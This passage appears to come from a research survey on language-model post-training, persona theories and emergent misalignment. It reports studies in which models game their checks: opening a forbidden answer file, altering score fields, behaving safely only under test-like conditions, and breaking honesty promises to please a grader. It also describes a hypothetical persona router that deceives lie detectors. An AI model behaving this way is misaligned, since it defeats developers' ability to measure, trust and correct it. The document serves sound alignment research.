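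One argument for elicitation is that little or no further training can produce much of the desired behavior. In the best-known example, LIMA (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 selected examples, without RL, and got a capable assistant. Prompts alone also work quite well, as Askell and colleagues had found with their 14 invented conversations. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt, the contractors' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. By the formula above, the prompt closed about half of the gap in reward.

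These baselines show how much helpful behaviour a base model can already produce, but they leave open whether the rest of the gap is also a matter of eliciting abilities the model already has. A preference for pleasant, well-organised answers is also a weak test of whether a model can solve hard problems.

Donoway and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't hold much knowledge, so most of what the fine-tuned models used must already have been in the pretrained models.

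Their 2026 paper offers a more general measure, excess description length. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, then for n examples

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − nL

EDL is the amount of useful information the model has absorbed from the training answers. Suppose two models both start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 1.39 nats, and both end at 0.1 after 1,000 examples. One reaches 0.1 after ten examples, so its EDL is about 13 nats, or 19 bits. The other improves steadily throughout training, and its EDL is about 930 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably knew the material already and only needed to learn what the task was. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to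 a comparable level, and that a single example often produced much of a model's best performance.

The most influential evidence on RL comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), whose results Yang (2026) summarises in *What Outcome RL Buys*. RL models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. With up to 1,024 attempts, only 0–1% of the problems on two mathematics tests were solved by the RL model but not by its base model.

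Pass@k with a large k is a good measure of whether RL has narrowed a model's range, but it is weaker evidence that the base model could already reason its way to an answer. One of the two tests was AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that made 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once, so researchers also have to check the reasoning.

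Yang avoided huge numbers of attempts by comparing 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using eight attempts per problem. Yang divided each gain into three parts:

- **finishing**, or answering before the token limit
- **reliability**, or being right more often once finished
- **reach**, or solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse

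Solving problems beyond the starting model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% were still in that category after Yang sampled the models again or read the solutions. When token limits were tight, the largest part of the change came from RL models finishing their answers within the limit. On problems where RL had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and their starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

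This is strong evidence about these 20 models, but all of them started from models that had already learned to reason at length, and all but two had at most 7 billion parameters. The main physics set also left out problems that one base model never solved, although Yang checked the result on 671 unfiltered problems. The study doesn't rule out that much larger or more varied RL would let a model solve problems its base model can't.

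Others argue that RL does expand the set of problems a model can solve, and Yang cites a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged RL has this effect. Yang's sample includes ProRL v2, a model trained this way, and its entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more of its answers. This is evidence against a large expansion in the physics problems it can solve, but not against one on tasks closer to its training.

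Marks and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text. In another, by Donoway and colleagues, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. In an earlier chess experiment, *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), models with 28 and 125 million parameters learned to play legal moves, but a million examples were not enough for them to solve every checkmate-in-one puzzle.

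Both chess experiments trained models on correct moves, which contain information the models may lack, whereas a reward only indicates whether an attempt succeeded. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), RL on checkable chess answers helped with beginner and intermediate puzzles but did little for expert ones, or made the model worse at them. So fine-tuning can teach new abilities, but that doesn't show that RL on a language model does.

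RL can create abilities in principle. Marks and colleagues note that networks that began with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through RL, without training on any human games. They expect elicitation to explain less of what post-training does as developers scale up post-training.

The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one also blurs on long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, so this is elicitation by most definitions, but for the user it is a new ability.

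### Other proxies

Post-training rewards match what developers want more closely than next-token prediction does, but they are still proxies. InstructGPT used contractors' judgments in place of users' judgments, and trained a reward model to predict what the contractors would prefer. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

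A small error in the reward model can matter a great deal if RL pushes hard enough. Suppose a base model gives good answers 50% of the time, plainly bad ones 49% and flattering but false ones 1%. The reward model correctly gives 1 to the good answers and 0 to the plainly bad ones, but it mistakenly gives 1.5 to the flattering ones. The KL-penalised optimum is then:

| β | Good | Plainly bad | Flattering but false | Average reward |
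| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 2% | 13% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 1.37 |

Weakening the penalty improves the model at first and then makes it much worse, while the average reward keeps rising. A developer who watched only the reward would choose the model in the last row.

Real raters have such preferences. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth links agreeable assistants to training that rewards answers likely to get a thumbs-up. Rewarding answers that a program can check avoids this problem but creates others, because the program usually checks only the result, not how the model got it. The company Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file of the answers, which it told them not to open. Under ordinary RL, which rewarded success, the models learned to open the file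 almost every time.

Such shortcuts can be hard to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four test environments learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, and alter a score field they could access. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

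### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that cheats on one kind of task may have learned only that trick. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions.

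To separate the two, they took checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it:

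| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint did what the grader was supposed to reward, so its honesty in the second condition is hardly reassuring.

Later checkpoints might simply absorb invented documents better. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against this from 14 coding tests, in which the documents described preferences about harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. During RL, the grader's preferences tended to gain influence relative to those of users or developers, while results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

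Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to exploit flawed tests shifted by 86.

These checkpoints are all unfinished models, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Reward-seeking can also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. However, it would help with a terrorist plot if it was told in the prompt that a grader would score the response and the grader was clearly visible.

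### Why unrewarded traits spread

Nobody rewarded these models for thinking about graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* how RL can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. Let s(y) measure how much of the trait an answer shows, and let ω(y) be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old model's answers is 1, so the change in the average level of the trait is

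E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, applied to a trait that is a fixed property of each answer. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped make them good.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 50% to 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 52%, even though the step rewarded only right answers.

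Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This is to be expected of a model that is poor at arithmetic, because following suggestions that are right half the time gets twice the reward of guessing, on average. The equation closely tracked the change during training. It also implies that a trait which never appears in the model's answers can't spread this way, so the result depends on the base model here too.

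Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents another mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it can work in almost any environment. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over ten environments, training can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them for 1,000 steps. With 1,000 environments, that falls to ten steps. Training can reinforce reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, in all 10,000 steps either way. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

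This makes the usual remedy for a bad proxy less promising. If a model has learned a narrow shortcut, developers can add training tasks on which the shortcut fails. But Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also do well on the new tasks, so training cannot use the reward to penalise it. Goodfire is trying to reward models for how they reach an answer as well as the answer itself, using signals inside the network that indicate cheating. Booth reports that this sharply reduced cheating in early tests, but only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems.

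## Is a language model a simulator of the authors in its training text?

Post-training can make a model act like a helpful assistant, or like a student who writes whatever the examiner wants. Many researchers think it does so mainly by selecting one of the characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. This idea explains several surprising experimental results, and tests of the networks' internals partly support it. But post-trained models also do things that no faithful predictor of human text would do, and the idea may become less accurate as developers do more RL.

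### One predictor, many characters

Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David puts his own ambitions first and writes a lukewarm reference. To assign that continuation a high probability, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

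In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a pseudonymous writer called janus built a general account of language models on observations like this. janus treats the trained model as a rule for continuing text, and calls the model the simulator and the characters in the text simulacra.

The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. These laws govern a student taking an exam, but if the student fails, nobody says the laws of physics failed, and another student under the same laws might pass. Similarly, a wrong answer from a model may show only that the prompt led it to imitate someone who doesn't know the answer. janus contrasts the simulator with older ideas of AI as an agent that pursues goals, an oracle that gives true answers, or a tool for one task. A simulator can produce text from any of these if the prompt makes such text likely.

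janus also argues that training a model to predict does not determine the goals of the characters it imitates. A good enough predictor can imitate a character with any goal, and with any level of skill up to its own. A lower loss therefore allows a better imitation of a doctor and also a better imitation of a con artist.

In pretraining, a language model only predicts text that already exists, so it can't improve its score by making that text more predictable. A system rewarded for predicting its own writing, by contrast, could get a perfect score by repeating one letter.

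Other researchers had similar ideas. Also in 2022, Jacob Andreas emphasised that a model can infer the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote a text. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described conversations with chatbots as role play. This description lets people talk about a chatbot's apparent beliefs without claiming that it literally has them.

### Is the simulator a useful idea?

Some critics think that calling a model a simulator adds little to saying that it predicts the next token of its training text. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a model that wrote reviews of films that don't exist, in the voices of characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating these characters, one might expect them to admit that they had never heard of the films. Next-token prediction explains the reviews more easily, because in ordinary text a film title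 and a reviewer's name are usually followed by a review, and people rarely publish text just to say that they don't know a film.

If a defender of the simulator view replied that the model was simulating a world in which the films exist, the view would fit either result, so it wouldn't have helped anyone predict what the model would write.

A better reply from defenders is that the plain statement leaves out useful facts about the text. Many people with different aims wrote it, so a model's behaviour should change a lot with the context. Predicting their writing well can also require a detailed picture of the world. People who dismiss models as "stochastic parrots" that only string likely words together tend to overlook this.

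Other critics worry that the word "simulator" leads to wrong conclusions. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* points out that the model's output reflects a distribution over many possible authors, such as a mixture of experts, laypeople and jokers, rather than one simulated person. It also notes that a system can predict text well and still write badly. The smallest GPT-2, for example, seems to predict web text better than people do but writes much worse.

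A comment on *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* collects further criticism. Habryka thinks the essay's core thesis is wrong. Turner credits the essay with pointing out a big gap in earlier thinking about AI, but says that talk of models "simulating stuff" often gives a false sense of understanding. Yudkowsky's example of the list of primes supports this worry. A model that predicts the list has to factor numbers that the list's author only multiplied, so the model's internal workings can't simply copy the author's.

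Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that generating text with a model is a simulation in which the text is what changes over time, which is true almost by definition. The second is that the network works internally by running a small copy of the world or of an author's mind. This is an empirical claim, and good predictions alone don't establish it. The first claim is enough to justify some practical advice, such as testing a model with several prompts before concluding that it can't do something. But we can't infer from it what the network computes or how it will behave after more training.

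### What RL does to a simulator

The argument that a predictor has no goals of its own relies on how pretraining works. Reinforcement learning, which developers have long used to train agents, rewards a model for the results of its own output, so it could turn a simulator into an agent.

One reply starts from the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, where each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original probability as the prior and e^(r/β) as the measure of how well the answer fits the evidence. With β = 1, the trained model gives the probabilities that the original predictor would give if it were also conditioned on the answer having to score well. On this reading, the trained model is still the same simulator and only has more information about the text it should produce.

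The reply gets weaker as β gets smaller. With β = 0.001, the formula counts the same evidence 1,000 times, and the result is a prediction of human text only in a very loose sense. So RL could in principle produce an agent, and experiments are needed to determine whether it has done so in current models.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extended the simulator view to post-trained models in February 2026, with what they call the persona selection model. They don't claim to have invented the idea. A persona is a character, real or fictional, whose way of writing and acting a model can reproduce. In pretraining, the model learns a distribution over personas. Post-training then provides evidence about one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the model predicts in a chat. Each training example gives more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have written that reply,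 and less to the others:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(reply | persona) × P(persona)

The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. Under this model, a good way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what the Assistant character would do.

Under the persona selection model, post-training can teach new skills, such as the exact format for calling a piece of software, and the Assistant need not resemble any single author. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesised result as a patchwork of many speakers, which could include values the developer never intended.

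Some evidence for the simulator view comes from odd things that assistants write. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping just before it would name a secret goal. The model filled in making paperclips, the standard goal in stories about AI takeovers. Post-training probably didn't reward any of these answers, but all of them are familiar from human writing.

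The persona selection model also has practical consequences. If a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it doesn't know them would be evidence that the Assistant lies, which could make it less honest elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't share them would avoid this problem.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.

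The persona selection model explains this by asking who would secretly put security holes into someone else's program. Here is an imaginary version of the calculation, with three possible Assistants:

| Persona | Share before training | Chance of writing the insecure code unasked | Share after one example | Share after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and well-meaning | 99% | 0.1% | 51% | 0.4% |
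| Careless | 0.9% | 5% | 23% | 8% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 26% | 91% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have been about equally likely to write it, so the shares would have stayed about the same. Experiments support this. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. It also disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

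Similar effects occur with harmless training data. A model fine-tuned to use old-fashioned names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned from paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of German replies, and answered in German when told that it was Pangolin.

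Fine-tuning changes a model in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but by much less. After 6,000 examples, the rule would give the malicious persona in the table practically all the weight. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

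One commenter thought the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, supporters of the persona selection model could have counted that as a success too. A defender replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about one in six adds an unrequested command giving every user full access to a file. The bird names are also hard to explain otherwise. Still, most of the evidence came before the persona selection model had a name, and predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

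### Looking for personas inside the network

If post-training selects a persona that already exists, the base model should contain traces of that persona. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how strongly the model is acting as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Shifting the activity toward the other end seems to make models stop identifying themselves as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant.

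Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break another network's activity into separate features. They found a feature that became more active after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they weakened it.

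Marks and colleagues warn that the features post-training reuses may just be easier to find than the ones it creates. Researchers can easily recognise and name a feature that also responds to human characters in ordinary text, but they might not understand one that RL created from scratch. Post-training does create some new features. In one study, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model, and Marks and colleagues note that such features often relate to refusals or chat formatting.

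Several tests published since February 2026 support a role for persona features. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models represent emotions in text as clearly as their post-trained versions do, and presents this as evidence for the persona selection model. The evidence is weak, because any theory in which post-training leaves most of a network unchanged would predict the same result. Experiments that change the features are more informative. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they could raise an aligned model's share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal.

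They also tested whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment, and found that a relevant meaning was not enough, because the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of AI models also mattered. A simple theory in which the model only infers who would write such a text doesn't predict this.

Nadaf tested the theory against a rival account, in which fine-tuning on bad advice changes whichever parts of the network help to produce it, and some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour too. To look for a persona that existed before the fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same responses twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once with instructions that described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the network's activity had to come from the description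 of the speaker.

The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. When Nadaf removed these directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more broad misalignment than the rival account would suggest. This makes sense if the data is evidence about a character, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad person than someone who gives it on one.

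This evidence has important gaps. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning in general rather than only the spread of that behaviour. Nadaf found the directions in a model that had already been through post-training, so they may not come from pretraining. The experiment also did not reproduce the contrast that made emergent misalignment look like an inference about character. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

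### More than selection

Two other experiments suggest that fine-tuning does more than choose among existing personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. Models trained on insecure code gave cruder answers, though they should still have been able to play these people well if the training had only given the Assistant a darker character. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

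The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code. Much of this drop came from fine-tuning in general, since training on secure code lowered consistency by 60%. But insecure code lowered it further in all four model families they tested, and they found no clear loss of general knowledge that could explain the difference. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken a model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as changing which one it plays by default.

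*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful character, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of chats where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the chats with insults.

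The models copied some characters more than others. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, the model showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

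The researchers then used this effect to study which characters the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories whose characters were the same except that they had attended either an elite or a less prestigious university. The Assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of characters from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. Developers don't train assistants to say they attended elite universities, so this similarity may be a side effect of training them to sound knowledgeable.

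These results support the idea that models represent the Assistant in much the same way as human characters. But they fit poorly with the idea that training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. A story about what one person told another contains no direct evidence about an AI assistant, and ordinary text has no polite expert who talks about bees when contradicted. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs influenced the Assistant no more than stories about people, although they should be better evidence of how an AI behaves.

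*Story Imprinting* proposes a simpler mechanism. If the network is in a similar internal state after an insult in a story and after an insult in a chat, it will tend to continue both in the same way. Personas would still matter because they are part of that state, but the model would not have to infer the Assistant's true character. It is unclear how much this matters in normal training, since the base model the researchers tested picked up the habits much less when they mixed the stories with other text, as in pretraining.

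### The coin flip

Some of an assistant's odd mistakes look like failures of imitation. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model is trying to play a knowledgeable assistant but failing, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a fictional scientist the wrong number. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any behaviour unlike a human's could count as failed imitation.

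Their coin-flip experiment is a more serious challenge. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip, so the model has to predict the user's next words rather than write the Assistant's reply.

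Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin, so a general bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. The post-trained model consistently assigned more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

This is a poor prediction. If the coin is fair and the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the expected loss is about 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each side 50%. Post-training has made the model worse at predicting an ordinary event, in a way that suits the Assistant. Similarly, when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, it changed the subject every time.

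These results rule out the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors of text that differ from base models only in how they play one character. They are weaker evidence about what post-trained models are instead. In the published example, the unwanted task is also a harmful request, so the model may have learned to steer all text away from harm without having preferences about tasks in general. A version with two harmless tasks, one the model likes and one it dislikes, would help distinguish these explanations.

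### Who has the goals?

Marks and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI system's goals could relate to the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. It has no goals of its own, so any goals the system pursues belong to the Assistant or another simulated character. At the other extreme, the network is itself an agent with possibly alien goals, and it plays the Assistant only as long as this is useful. People often draw this hidden agent as a shoggoth (a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories) wearing a friendly mask.

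The router, a fairly simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use, is between them. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users talking, the model could learn to switch personas whenever a user seems to be losing interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its personas did.

Marks and colleagues show how a router could also deceive people without any persona lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. The developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. A detector that looks for signs of lying inside the network might catch Alice but miss the switch to Bob. One commenter suggested building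 both kinds of model and testing whether a detector trained on the one that lies works on the one that switches.

All of these views can explain the coin flip. If the network is an agent, it may have adopted preferences like the Assistant's. If it is an operating system, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, including the user. The network could also have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. But outside chats, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do, as when the request for a poem about cats turned into programming settings. This makes a powerful hidden agent less likely in current models, since we would expect its goals to show up in more places.

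### What to expect as RL grows

The three views make different predictions about models with much more RL:

| View | Where the goals are | What more RL should produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | In the simulated characters | Changes in the Assistant's character, with familiar human traits behind any bad behaviour |
| Router | Partly in the mechanism that chooses the character | Behaviour that always resembles some character, with switches that serve the reward |
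| Hidden agent | In the network itself | Lasting goals that the Assistant's character doesn't explain, including outside chats |

If post-training mostly elicits abilities that a model already has, personas should remain important. Marks and colleagues add that reusing a character the network can already play is easier than building an agent from scratch. Personas could become less important if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. But the internet now contains a lot of text about AI assistants, which gives new models a more detailed character to imitate.

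People who find the persona selection model useful say that, in their experience, it didn't become a worse guide during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement. The o3 checkpoints that increasingly sided with their grader are also inconclusive. RL could have selected a persona, since a student who writes for the examiner is a familiar human character, but it could also have built a router or an agent that responds to rewards.

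The Assistant might also change gradually, without anything else taking over. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to evolution, which turned the same set of bones into very different limbs. With enough RL, the Assistant could develop from a character that resembles someone in the training text into one that resembles nobody in it. Developers would then have a single character to study, but human psychology would be a worse guide to it.

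Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating the coin-flip experiment at many checkpoints of a long RL run. If the Assistant's traits are only leaking into other text, the preferences that appear outside chats should match the Assistant's preferences inside them. A preference that grew stronger outside chats but never appeared in the Assistant's choices would be much better evidence of a hidden agent.

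## Can pretraining itself be aimed closer to what developers want?

If post-training mostly selects among characters and skills that a model learned in pretraining, developers have good reason to improve pretraining too. They have tried changing the training text, marking or weighting parts of it so that the model treats them differently, and changing what the model has to predict. Changing the text has the best evidence so far, and it leaves the training objective unchanged.

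### Adding worked reasoning

An ideal predictor reproduces the distribution of its training text, so changing the text changes the model. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that ordinary text often gives a problem and its answer but leaves out the steps between them. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) added text that includes the steps. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, taken from a large, varied dataset for one model, a small dataset of higher quality for another, and both for the third.

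| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7 | 34.0 (with twice as much SFT data) |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after SFT were harder, so scores are comparable only within a column. Adding the small dataset to the large one had no apparent benefit until after SFT, when it raised scores by four points. After RL, the model pretrained on both datasets averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the model pretrained on neither.

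Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. That is too strong, since they only tried doubling the SFT data. The post-training recipe may also have been a poor fit for the ordinary model, whose average on two broad knowledge tests was 47% before post-training and 39% after SFT and RL, although the test formats differed. The gains from adding reasoning data were also mostly in the subjects it covered. On tests of common sense and reading, it raised the average by about one point at most.

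### Describing how AIs behave

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AIs described in their training text. They used 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. For 2,671 of these, they had language models write thousands of news articles, papers and stories about AIs in similar situations, and they generated no texts for the rest.

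They then pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

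Part of the effect remained after post-training. With identical SFT and direct preference optimisation, and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has learned to represent it well.

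The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points. Adding them throughout pretraining cut the score on the easier ARC science questions from 85% to 74%, though some of that drop may be chance because each condition was run only once. Adding them only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well and used about a tenth as many documents. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

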